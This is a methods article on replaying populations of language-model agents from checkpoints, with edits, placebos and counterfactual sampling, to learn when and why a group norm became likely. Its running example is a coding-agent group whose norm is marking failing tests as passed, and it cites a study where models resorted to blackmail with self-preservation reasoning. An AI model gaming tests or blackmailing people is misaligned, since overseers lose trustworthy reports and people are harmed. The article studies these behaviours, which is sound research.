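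The largest change came between rounds 10 and 20, when the estimated chance of the norm rose by 55 points. The interval is 34 to 69, so sampling error cannot explain the rise. At round 20 the norm was likely but avoidable, since 12 of the 40 replays ended without it. By round 30 it was close to settled. Four checkpoints are too few to show whether the chance rose steadily between rounds 10 and 20, jumped in a single round, or dipped first.

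Because the investigator chose a run that ended in the norm, the outcome probability had to rise to 1 by round 40 from wherever it began, even if every step was luck. The replays show when it rose and how suddenly.

The norm's probability at any moment is the average of its possible later values, weighted by their chances. If the true probability at round 10 was 0.15, at most 0.15/0.70, or about 21%, of continuations from there could ever reach a point where the norm was 70% likely. The original group did reach such a point, so whatever made the norm likely between rounds 10 and 20 was not bound to happen as of round 10.

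### Searching from coarse to fine

Replaying from every round is wasteful if most of the change happened in a few of them. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest replaying from widely spaced checkpoints first, finding the interval with the largest change, and then replaying from points inside it.

For the coding group, the next set of replays could start from round 15. If 8 of 40 end in the norm, most of the rise probably came later, and the investigator can try round 17 next. Repeatedly halving the window narrows ten rounds down to one with at most four checkpoints, while replaying from every round in between would take nine. In a run of 1,000 rounds, halving would take about ten checkpoints instead of 999. The group's state still has to be saved at every round, because nobody knows beforehand which rounds the replays will start from.

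Halving works well if there is one main jump. If the chance climbs steadily, each half of the window will contain a similar share of the rise, and there will be no single moment to find. The search can also miss a rise that a later fall cancels. For example, if the chance had reached 50% in round 5 and dropped back by round 10, the four checkpoints above would not show it.

Random error can send the search into the wrong half of a window. It also tends to exaggerate the jump that the search finds, because the search repeatedly selects the largest differences. A sensible check is to run new replays from the two checkpoints where the search ended and estimate the jump from those replays alone.

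Investigators can also run more replays at the checkpoints where they matter most. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for testing alarms on robots, restarts a robot from saved moments to learn whether an intervention could still rescue its task. It runs four replays per checkpoint at first, and 16 near the point where recovery stops being possible. It bases its decision on a cautious lower estimate of the success rate, because a few runs can succeed by luck. Even four successes in four replays give a 95% Wilson interval that starts at about 51%.

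An investigator can also use the log to choose which checkpoints to replay. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) presents a program that predicts which events in a multi-agent run had large effects. On unfamiliar types of run, its top five choices recovered 93% of the events that a fixed reference procedure had marked as important. The method does not yet cover replays with fresh randomness, so it could help select checkpoints, but estimating p(t) would still require replays.

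### How many replays does a verdict need?

The number of replays needed depends on the size of the change the investigator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, about a dozen replays per checkpoint are enough. A rise from 15% to 25% needs about 250, and one from 10% to 15% needs nearly 700. Forty replays are therefore enough to detect the coding group's main jump, but too few to determine whether agent 4's post had a small effect.

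Many studies of agent populations use fewer runs than this. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert planned 20 runs of the naming game for each combination of network and memory, and calculated that this would keep the standard error of a success rate below about 0.12. Twenty runs are enough to compare averages over many combinations, as they did, but the 95% margin of error on any one rate could exceed 20 percentage points.

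#### Outcomes that never appear

By the rule of three, an outcome that appears in none of n replays could still have a probability as high as about 3/n. At that probability, it would appear three times on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Blount used the rule for the original strain of bacteria. None of 8.4 trillion cells gained the ability to use citrate, so the rate was probably below 3 divided by 8.4 trillion, or about 3.6 per ten trillion cells per generation.

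If the norm appeared in none of 40 replays, the upper limit on its probability for the coding group would be about 7.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 replays without the norm. The rule also works in reverse, so 300 replays that all end in the norm would support a probability of at least 99%.

#### Comparing checkpoints

Investigators should compare two checkpoints by calculating an interval for the difference in how often their replays end in the norm, instead of checking whether the checkpoints' separate intervals overlap. Suppose 12 of 40 replays from one checkpoint end in the norm, and 22 of 40 from the next. The separate intervals, 18–45% and 40–69%, overlap. But the interval for the difference runs from 3 to 44 percentage points, which is reasonable evidence of a rise.

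With many checkpoints, some differences will look significant by chance. If the true probability stayed flat for 30 rounds and the investigator compared each round with the next at the 5% level, they should expect one or two false jumps. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) applied it when looking for the latest point at which clarifying an ambiguous task still helped a single agent. The study compared clarification at five moments with no clarification. When critical information about the goal was missing, the last significant benefit came 30% of the way through the run. For several other kinds of information, no moment showed a significant benefit, which may mean only that the effects were too small to detect.

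The correction also makes real jumps harder to detect. Blount and his co-workers avoided this problem by running one test per experiment, on the average generation of the successful bacteria. Before looking for the exact round, an investigator can use a similar test to establish that the chance rose over the run.

#### Replays that are miscounted or missing

More replays cannot correct a faulty rule for recognising the norm. Suppose the program that classifies the runs detects 90% of real norms but also reports a norm in 5% of runs that have none. If the true probability is p, the expected share of reported norms is

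0.90p + 0.05(1 − p).

A norm with a true probability of 1% would then be recorded in about 6% of replays, and running more replays would not correct the error. The errors also shrink every difference between checkpoints to 85% of its true size, if the error rates are the same at each checkpoint. When an outcome is rare, every apparent success is worth checking by hand. Blount and his co-workers, for example, retested each apparent citrate user on two kinds of plate.

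Lenski's laboratory nearly lost its discovery by mistaking it for contamination. In January 2003, a team member noticed that the flask had turned cloudy. Every earlier cloudy flask had been contaminated, so the laboratory ended the population, although it had found no clear sign of contamination. In March it restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. This time tests showed that the bacteria were *E. coli* growing on citrate. The restart was in effect an unplanned replay from a checkpoint at which about 1% of the bacteria could already use citrate.

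Unfinished replays can distort the count too. If 28 of 35 completed replays end in the norm and five others crash, the share is 80% of completed replays but could be from 70% to 83% of all 40. Crashes may be more common in one kind of replay, for example if the board grows too long when agents keep reporting failures. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, requires a record of every replay that stops early.

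#### Why the original run does not count

The original run should not count as a forty-first replay, even though it also started from round 0 and ended in the norm. The investigator is studying it because it ended that way. If the group had kept reporting failures, nobody would have replayed the run, so including it would add a guaranteed success.

With 40 replays, counting the original run causes a small error, changing the estimate from 10% (4 of 40) to 12% (5 of 41). The error matters much more when the outcome is rare. Ferguson and Lalejini estimated the initial chance of success at 0.3%, from 3 successes in 1,000 populations. If they had run 100 replays from the first generation of one of the successful populations and seen no successes, adding the original would have given 1 in 101, or about 1%, more than three times their estimate.

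The original run belongs in the count if the investigator also counts every other run it was chosen from. For example, a company that operates 500 groups of coding agents and finds the norm in one of them can fairly estimate the norm's probability at 1 in 500, as long as the groups started alike and the company checked them all.

### What the date of a jump leaves open

A jump between two checkpoints shows when the chance changed, but not why. Even a single round of the coding group contains up to twelve replies, changes to the code and updates to every agent's memory, so identifying the cause requires edited replays that change one of these at a time. In Population B, two mutations appeared in the main line of descent at the jump, and either or both could have been responsible. In Population A, that line did not change, so the cause must have been elsewhere in the population or in which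 programs happened to reproduce.

Sometimes the probability is low at every checkpoint, right up to the outcome. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) found this in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, which investigated a later event in the same population of bacteria. Cells that could not use citrate had survived alongside those that could for more than 10,000 generations, then died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. The researchers suspected that the citrate users had evolved into stronger competitors. They ran 20 replays from generation 43,500 and 20 from generation 40,000, each for 500 generations, and the cells that could not use citrate survived in all 40.

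The vulnerable cells survived in all 20 replays from generation 43,500, but by the rule of three, their chance of extinction could still have been as high as about 15%. Turner and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that the original extinction was ordinary bad luck. Thousands of the vulnerable cells should have survived each daily transfer, and when the researchers added such cells to populations from after the extinction, the cells established themselves again. The researchers concluded that an accidental disturbance in the laboratory had probably killed them off.

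If the coding group's norm was in place at round 40 of the original run but never appears in 40 replays from round 35, the replays may lack something that affected the original, such as a private message from a human maintainer or a server fault, or the checkpoint may be incomplete.

The timing of a jump in the norm's probability also applies only to the run that was replayed. Ferguson and Lalejini's three populations all solved the same task, but one became much more likely to succeed while its best score did not change, another as its score rose, and the third only at the last moment. The researchers say that nobody yet knows how well such findings generalize to other populations or systems. A second coding group might develop the norm after a different event in round 30. Or its chance of developing the norm might reach 70% by round 20, and the group might still end up reporting every failure.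 To learn how these norms usually become likely, an investigator would need to replay several groups, including some that never developed the norm. Otherwise the sample would contain only runs in which the chance eventually rose to 1.

### Has anyone dated a norm among AI agents?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have replayed a population of language-model agents from successive checkpoints to find out when a norm became likely. Several studies have used parts of the method for other purposes.

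*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* has a similar design, with unedited replays from the start of every in-game day, but each replay covered only that day. Continuing them to the end of the game would show how each side's chance of winning changed from day to day, though this would still measure who wins rather than whether a norm forms.

Alisch and colleagues copied every agent in their simulated social world at scheduled checkpoints, including its persona and memory. They questioned the copies separately so that the measurements would not disturb the world, but they did not restart the whole population from the copies. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) replays committees of five agents that discuss health financing for 20 rounds and choose among three policies. It examines whether a departure in the transcript later affects the agents' preferences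 or changes only the text.

We therefore don't know whether norms among agents usually become likely suddenly, as in Populations A and B, or gradually. Tanaka's model of sampling drift gives some reason to expect gradual change in large groups with no shared bias, because each message moves the group's average belief only slightly. A sudden jump in such a group would suggest that something other than the buildup of ordinary messages had changed the odds, such as a new rule for the board that reached every agent at once.

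## What does removing an agent or editing a message show?

Once control replays have shown roughly when the coding group's norm became likely, edited replays can test which agents or messages were responsible. The effect of an edit is

effect = p_edited(t) − p_control(t),

where both terms are outcome probabilities from the same checkpoint, at round t. A negative effect means that the edit made the norm less likely. Suppose 28 of 40 control replays from round 20 end with the agents passing failed tests, compared with 20 of 40 when the investigator removes agent 4. The estimated effect is −20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 1.

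This estimate applies only to the group at round 20. By then other agents had copied agent 4, and removing agent 4 does not undo the copying. To estimate what its "known noise" post contributed in round 6, the investigator has to edit a checkpoint from around that time.

Multi-agent runs can change a good deal when repeated, even without an edit. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks. When they reran the tasks from the beginning at temperature zero, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. When they instead restored the recorded history up to a chosen step and let the agents continue with no edit, it recurred 81% of the time.

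### Deleting an agent or replacing it

Deleting agent 4 leaves a group of eleven. The turn order shifts, the others take over its work, and any agent that asks it a question gets no reply. Chance also affects the outcome more in a smaller group, as the naming games showed. The definition of the norm changes too, because nine agents are 75% of twelve but 82% of eleven. The measured effect includes all these changes as well as the loss of agent 4's influence.

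A stand-in, which takes the place of the removed agent, keeps the group at twelve but has an influence of its own.

| Edit | What else it changes | What the effect describes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete agent 4 | Group size, turn order and workload | The group with one member fewer |
| Replace it with an agent that works but never posts | The board is quieter and questions go unanswered | The loss of agent 4's messages |
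| Replace it with a new agent on the same model | The newcomer does not know the code and may learn the habit from the board | The loss of agent 4's memories |
| Replace it with an agent that reports every failure | The group gains a permanent dissenter | An opponent in place of a follower |

A few committed agents can overturn a convention, so if the dissenter replaces agent 4 and the norm disappears, the cause might be the dissenter's reports rather than agent 4's absence. Doing what the group's instructions require doesn't make the dissenter neutral. No stand-in is completely neutral, so a sensible precaution is to try two and report both results.

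The choice also depends on which part of the agent the investigator suspects. Alisch and colleagues separated persona from memory by swapping them between agents in their simulated social world. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one world. They then made copies of ordinary agents that kept their own personas but had the authoritarian agent's memories, and copies of the authoritarian agent that had ordinary memories. All the copies completed 40 tasks outside the running world. The researchers scored the results by distance from the average ordinary agent, with the most extreme authoritarian result set to 1.

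| Persona | Memories | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Across twenty pairs of agents, swapping in either the authoritarian agent's memory or its persona moved an ordinary agent more than halfway towards the authoritarian one, with memory moving it slightly further. A stand-in that inherits agent 4's memories would therefore probably keep much of agent 4's influence. All twenty pairs used the same authoritarian agent and the same model, so persona or memory might matter more with another combination.

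Alisch and colleagues also restarted the world from its saved end state, once unchanged as a control and once with the memories and conversation histories of two agents swapped. One of the two was the authoritarian agent, which had gone silent by then. The ordinary agent that received its memories and history took no actions on the platforms for 24 hours, compared with 49 in the control. Another restart swapped the states of two active agents. In the control, one of them received 574 messages from a regular partner. After the swap, the partner sent that agent no messages and sent 30 to the other agent, which now had the first agent's memories.

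The platform stored which accounts each agent followed, so exchanging the agents' memories left their feeds unchanged. An investigator who gives agent 4's memories to a stand-in must likewise decide whether the stand-in gets agent 4's permissions, subscriptions and unread mail. These restarts are the closest that published work has come to an edited replay of a whole agent population. But each condition ran only once, which is too few to estimate how probable an outcome was, and the measurements covered individual behaviour and partnerships, not a norm.

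### What a deleted message leaves behind

If the investigator deletes agent 4's post from the board at round 20, its content may survive in code comments, other agents' memories and replies that quote it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, studied the same problem in single agents that have to forget something, such as a home address or a planted instruction. Deleting the stored memory did not change how often the agents revealed the information, because they had already worked it into their summaries and plans. Redacting the source stopped the agents from using the original words, but in 80% of episodes they still acted on a preference that the user had withdrawn. Searching the coding group's files for "known noise" would likewise miss paraphrases.

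Yao and colleagues prove that, unless one can trace the influence of every token, the only state certain to be free of an item's influence is one from before the item arrived. If it arrived at step τ of a run that has reached step T, the agent has to repeat T − τ + 1 steps. For agent 4's post, one would restore a checkpoint from just before the post and regenerate everything after it. The replays then also resample the random choices in rounds 6 to 20, so they estimate the post's effect on the group's chances as of round 6. Its effect at round 20 can't be isolated as well, except for the part that still depends on the copy on the board.

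Even after a complete deletion, another agent may write the same thing. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in the written reasoning of single models. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and counted how many times they had to do this before the idea stopped reappearing. In tests where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

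Suppose that in half the edited replays, another coding agent dismisses a failure as noise in round 7. The measured effect of deleting agent 4's post will then be small, even if the norm depends on somebody writing such a post. Counting only the replays where nobody else writes one, as Macar and colleagues do for one of their measures, could exaggerate the effect, because those may be the replays in which the agents were already inclined to report failures. The investigator can instead redraw any reply that dismisses a failure as noise, in every replay. This avoids the selection problem, but it measures the effect of banning the idea rather than deleting one post.

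### Unnatural edits and placebo edits

An edit can also change the result by being out of character. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning to see whether this would prevent blackmail. Sentences written by the researchers or taken from other models or contexts changed the blackmail rate little. Sentences that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the neighbouring text, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. Sentences from outside the model often fitted badly, and the models ignored or soon overrode them.

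Messages between agents may be less sensitive to this than private reasoning, because agents expect others to write differently from themselves. Still, the other agents could ignore an odd message or start discussing it. A more natural way to replace agent 4's post is to restore the run to just before the post and sample new replies until agent 4 treats the failure differently.

A placebo edit helps to detect such side effects. It goes through the same editing procedure as the real edit but should preserve the meaning, for example by paraphrasing agent 4's post. If the placebo changes the outcome probability, the wording or the procedure matters, and the real edit's effect may not come from the content it removed. Canale and Soulis's "paired placebo" repeated an agent's original action, so it was a control replay. A study needs both a control replay and a placebo edit, because only the placebo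 edit changes the text.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* used both. Its agents played Werewolf, a game in which seven players, two of them secretly werewolves, discuss whom to vote out. The researchers ran five replays for each living player on each day. Two were controls, and the other three rewrote that player's messages, one in simpler language, one in richer language and one in a neutral paraphrase that served as the placebo. All five shared the same model replies up to the player's first rewritten message.

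| Version of the player's messages | Other players' votes that differed from the original game |
|---|---|
| Control (original wording) | 14.2% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 12.1% |
| Simpler language | 16.3% |
| Richer language | 16.0% |

Simpler language and richer language each changed about 4 percentage points more votes than the placebo, but only about 2 points more than the control. The figures differ because the placebo changed fewer votes than the control, a gap within sampling error. None of the differences remained significant after correction for 15 comparisons. In a second experiment, with 2,890 replays, changing how politely a player spoke did not detectably change the votes either.

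After each day, players rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10. The estimated effects of simpler and richer language on these trust ratings were close to zero, with intervals within 0.03 points, so the study can rule out all but a tiny effect on trust, though not on votes.

The researchers also had to check that their edits worked as intended. When a rewrite failed the automatic checks twice, the program sent the original wording. This happened for 11% of messages in one politeness condition, which would weaken any real effect. The researchers dropped indirect phrasing after both human judges found that only 1 of 13 such rewrites kept its meaning. Each replay lasted one day, so the results don't show whether tone could influence a norm that develops over 40 rounds.

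### Does the effect depend on the wording or the model?

Even if a paraphrase has no effect, one edit tests only one wording on one model. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by adding a sentence about behaviour to every agent's profile and comparing each run with a matched run that lacked it. In their largest experiment, which covered four models and 26 wordings of each sentence, groups of four agents decided how much of their money to put into a shared project. Without any added sentence, agents contributed in 84.8% of their decisions.

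Telling agents to take whatever option left them the most money reduced that share by 78.6 percentage points, and all 26 wordings lowered it. Giving agents a dislike of ending up with less than the others had almost no effect on average, but only because half the wordings moved contributions in the opposite direction from the prediction. A sentence about matching what others were expected to give raised contributions by 12 points when it came at the end of the profile, but by only about 4 near the beginning.

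These were additions at the start of a run, and the outcome was a contribution rate, so the figures do not apply to deleted messages or drifted norms. They do show that an investigator who replaces agent 4's post with a single alternative may be measuring a quirk of that alternative. Trying several alternatives and repeating the comparison on a second model would show whether the effect depends on the choice of alternative or model.

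Liu and colleagues also checked when effects appeared. In another game, the sentence "You tend to do what the people around you were doing" raised contributions by 1.76 credits. But the increase appeared in the first period, before agents had seen anyone else's contribution, so imitation could not have started it. The same check works for the coding group. If agents behave differently before they could have read the edited post, something other than the post must have changed.

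### Breaking a rule and restoring it

Investigators can test a group's rules the same way they test its messages. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* replayed shared histories three ways: with a rule intact, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored after the break. The restored version controls for the tampering itself. If it behaves like the intact one, the tampering did no lasting harm.

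In one task, a team had to choose between the verdicts BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA with a weight of two each. Two others supported DELTA with a weight of three each, but both copied one news story, so the rule was to count them once. BETA wins four to three with the rule intact, and DELTA should win six to four with the rule broken. In one run with the broken rule, the team still answered BETA. The agent that combined the reports had instructions that happened to repeat the rule, and it discounted the copy on its own.

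In 72 runs, the researchers broke rules about which reports to accept and how to count them, and the team still answered correctly in 43. Most failures occurred because an agent reached its length limit before answering. With a higher limit, 58 of the 72 runs were correct. When the researchers instead broke rules for delivering information, keeping shared records or submitting the answer, every run failed, because they had left the team no other way to reach the right answer.

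The outcome was a correct answer, but the same difficulty arises with norms. A small effect may mean that a rule or message has no influence, or that something else in the group has the same influence.

### When either of two messages is enough

Suppose that at the very end of round 20, agent 7 posts that a nightly job already catches intermittent failures (message A), and agent 10 posts a draft checklist with the line "mark as passed" (message B). Nobody else has read either message yet, so the investigator can delete them cleanly from the board and from their authors' memories. Replays give these probabilities:

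| Messages kept | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 |
| B only | 0.60 |
| A only | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Deleting either message alone lowers the chance by 10 points. Deleting both lowers it by 60, three times the sum of the separate effects. Each message gives the agents a reason to stop reporting failures, and they are nearly as likely to stop with one message as with both.

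An investigator who tests one message at a time will probably miss this. With 40 replays per version, a norm would be expected to form in 28 control replays and 24 replays without A. The interval for that difference runs from a 29-point fall to an 11-point rise. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 350 replays of each version, while about ten of each would be enough to detect the effect of deleting both messages.

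The "but for" test of causation fails here too. Under this test, an event caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. In the coding group, neither message would count as a cause under this test, because the norm remains more likely than not without either one.

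The test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses an example from earlier work in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Her throw was plainly a cause, although the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this preemption, and they use "overdetermination" for cases where both causes operate and either would have been enough.

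Replays can help tell the two apart. With A and B, both messages are in the original log. In preemption, deleting agent 4's post would prompt a substitute that is not in the log, perhaps from an agent that had not made the same point because agent 4 already had.

### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of "actual cause" for such cases. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how they depend on one another, and apply the "but for" test under altered circumstances. If we suppose that Billy did not throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause. To keep Billy's throw from also counting, they add further conditions and include variables for whose rock hits the bottle.

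Halpern's later version is simpler, because it allows other facts to be held fixed only as they actually were. An event X is then a cause of an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had been different while some set of other facts stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. The equivalent test in the coding group is to delete agent 4's post and prevent any other agent from writing the substitute, since none did in the original run. If the norm then disappears, agent 4's post was a cause.

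To apply the definition to messages A and B, we treat the norm as certain if at least one of them is present and impossible otherwise. If B is kept as it was, removing A changes nothing, so A alone is not a cause under Halpern's version. The pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each message part of a cause. The original definition lets us suppose that B was absent, so under it A is a cause by itself. The corresponding experiment deletes B from both the edited and the comparison replays, and A then adds 50 points.

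The definitions suggest which combinations to test, but they are hard to apply to a real group. They assume that background conditions determine everything and give a yes-or-no answer, while replays yield probabilities such as 0.60 and 0.10. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) extends Halpern's version to probabilities, while earlier extensions started from the original version. The equations also cannot be circular, but agents constantly influence one another. Giving every agent separate variables for each round solves that problem, but the model then has hundreds or thousands of variables.

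Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on how the investigator models the situation. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a very similar one. For instance, if a model of the coding group has no variable for substitute posts, the investigator can't hold them fixed when deleting agent 4's post, so that post would not count as a cause.

Researchers also disagree on the right definition of a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls Halpern and Pearl's definitions by far the most influential, but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) applies the term "overdetermination" whenever a theory recognises a cause that fails the "but for"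 test, so what counts as overdetermination can depend on the theory. Investigators can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the probability for each combination they tested, as in the table for A and B, and letting readers decide which messages to call causes.

### When no single removal matters

Suppose an investigator removes each agent in turn, then each message, and never sees a clear change in how often the norm emerges. If the estimates are precise, this shows that no single agent or message was necessary to keep the norm likely from that checkpoint, given everything else that was present. The messages may still have had influence, and the norm may not have been inevitable. For example, if either of two messages was enough to make the norm likely, removing only one would change little, even though the norm would be unlikely if both were removed.

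A norm with no single origin might come from many interchangeable messages, or from a bias that all the agents share. To tell which, the investigator can delete every message that gives a reason for passing a failing test. If the norm becomes rare, the messages mattered together. Deleting half of them at a time may not locate the important ones, because A and B could be in different halves, so one of them would always remain. Deleting them all and then restoring them one by one works better. Restoring either A or B alone would raise the norm's probability from 0.10 to 0.60, although this does not settle how to divide the credit between them.

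If the norm keeps returning even with all those messages removed, the investigator should check for other causes. The agents may share a bias from training, their instructions may be ambiguous, or their memories may still contain the habit. Replaying from round 0 can rule out the memories, since no agent has formed any by then.

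## Does a replay show what would have happened in this very run?

Removing agent 4 at round 20 lowered the estimated chance of the norm from 70% to 50%. Those figures describe many possible continuations from round 20, but only one took place. To blame agent 4 is to claim that, in that continuation, the group would have kept reporting failures if agent 4 had been absent and the random draws had been the same. Edited replays don't test this claim directly, because each uses new random draws.

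*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning to separate interventional questions from counterfactual ones. Interventional questions are about how often an outcome follows a change, while counterfactual questions are about what the change would have done in a case that has already occurred.

### Keeping the luck and changing the message

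Researchers make the counterfactual question precise with a structural causal model. Like Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, it has an equation for each variable, and it also represents luck as a hidden random input, called noise. For one agent's reply, the equation is

reply = f(message, noise).

Given the message and the noise, the reply is certain. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, apply to the treatment of simulated patients:

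1. Infer the noise from what happened.
2. Make the change.
3. Run the equations forward with the same noise.

Suppose a coding agent passes a test whenever a hidden number, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, is below its probability of passing. That probability is 0.6 if the agent has read agent 4's post and 0.3 if it hasn't. In the original run, the agent read the post and passed, so its number was below 0.6. There is a 50% chance that the number was also below 0.3, in which case the agent would have passed without the post. In an edited replay that removes the post and draws a new number, the agent would have only a 30% chance of passing. The counterfactual figure is higher because the original pass rules out numbers above 0.6, which the replay could still draw.

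### Different answers from the same evidence

The 50% depends on how the equation uses the noise, and no experiment can reveal that. Suppose an agent agrees to ignore intermittent failures half the time, whether it reads agent 4's message or an edited version. In the original run it read agent 4's message and agreed. Three models fit these facts:

| How luck enters the model | Would the agent have agreed after the edited message? |
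|---|---|
| One hidden coin decides the reply to either message | Certainly |
| The edited message reverses what the coin decides | Certainly not |
| Each message has its own coin | Half the time |

The edit never changes the agent's reply in the first model and always changes it in the second. But in all three models the agent agrees in half of all runs, whichever message it gets, so every log and every set of fresh-seed replays fits them equally well. Telling the models apart would require seeing how the agent replies to both messages with the same luck, and each run shows only one reply.

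With AI agents, unlike patients, an investigator can look up how the program turns random numbers into tokens, and so get a definite answer about what would have happened under that program. But a different sampling routine could leave each token's probability unchanged and still give the opposite answer. The answer for agent 4 would then depend on a software detail that doesn't affect how often the agents take any given action.

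*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the equivalent of separate coins. Its method keeps a logged action if the agent's situation is unchanged and draws a new one if it differs. Under this assumption, an ordinary edited replay answers the counterfactual question, as long as the investigator copies from the log every reply and outside event whose inputs the edit didn't change. The agent in the earlier example would then have had a 30% chance of passing the test without the post, rather than 50%.

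### Noise monotonicity

Other researchers assume that luck carries over from one situation to the other. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, they usually assume monotonicity, which means that a change that makes the outcome more likely overall never prevents it in any single case. This rules out the reversed coin. Oberst and Sontag describe such assumptions as "plausible (though untestable)".

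Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, use a version that allows more than two outcomes, called noise monotonicity. The investigator puts the possible outcomes in an order and assumes that more noise never leads to an earlier outcome, whatever the inputs x:

if u₁ < u₂, then f(x, u₁) ≤ f(x, u₂).

Triantafyllou and colleagues study how an agent's action affects an outcome through other agents' responses. They prove that, under the assumption of noise monotonicity, this effect has a single value for a given run. They also prove that, whichever order the investigator picks, some model satisfying the assumption can reproduce all the probabilities in the kind of multi-agent process they study, so the data can never show that the order is wrong.

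With three or more outcomes, the order can decide the answer. Oberst and Sontag give a numerical example, which fits the coding group if agent 7 can respond to a failing test in four ways:

| Agent 7's response | Probability with agent 4's post | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask agent 4 about it | 25% | 0% |
| Mark the test as passed | 25% | 25% |
| Run the test again | 30% | 25% |
| Report the failure | 20% | 50% |

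In the original run, agent 7 marked the test as passed. Under noise monotonicity, the four responses lie end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and the noise is a point on that line and determines the response. In the order shown, "mark as passed" covers 0.25 to 0.50, so the noise was in that range. Without the post, the same range belongs to "run the test again", so agent 7 would certainly have rerun the test. Swapping the last two responses in the order gives a different model, in which the range belongs to "report the failure" and agent 7 would certainly have reported it.

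Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how much a wrong order matters in a simulation of six agents moving through a network, where they knew the true model. Some wrong orders caused large errors in the estimated effects. Exactly reversing the right order did little harm, because measuring the noise from the other end of the line gives the same model. The moves "up", "down" and "straight" have only a few possible orders to compare, but an agent's possible messages have far more, and the log contains no evidence for preferring one over another.

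Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, describe a simulated patient whose treatment by a clinician and an AI assistant failed. They estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. This estimate relies on the same assumption, noise monotonicity, so a different ordering of outcomes might change it.

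### Gumbel-max sampling

Gumbel-max sampling avoids the need for an order by giving each option its own noise. For each option v, with probability p_v, the program draws a number u_v evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

g_v = −log(−log u_v).

It then chooses the option with the highest value of log p_v + g_v, which selects each option v with probability p_v. To answer a counterfactual question, the investigator keeps every g_v and replaces the original probabilities with those after the edit.

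Oberst and Sontag prove that this method has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means the choice can switch to another option only if that option's probability has grown relative to that of the original choice. Without the post, agent 7 was less likely to run the test again and equally likely to pass it, so its choice can switch to reporting the failure but not to rerunning the test. Because the edit leaves the probability of passing unchanged, the chance that agent 7 would still have passed the test is 1 divided by the sum of the larger figure in each row, or 1/(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.50), which is about 77%. The remaining 23% is the chance that it would have reported the failure.

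Stability is an assumption, though an attractive one. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use the method to rewrite student essays and call the model "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure". Ravfogel and colleagues defend it mainly on the grounds that psychologists have long used similar models of how people choose.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied Gumbel-max sampling to text by saving the state of the random-number generator at every token. In one test, a small Llama model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who ends up alone with her regrets. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the new story soon departed from the original. With the saved noise, it repeated the next sentence word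 for word before diverging, and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. The researchers also changed single tokens in two small models' answers to 2,000 prompts. Text written with the saved noise was, on average, closer to the original than text written with fresh noise.

Shared noise may do little to keep twelve agents close to their original behavior for 20 rounds if changing a name can turn a sad ending into a happy one. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that small differences between tokens quickly add up to a different text. These experiments regenerated single texts, so they don't show how fast a population would diverge.

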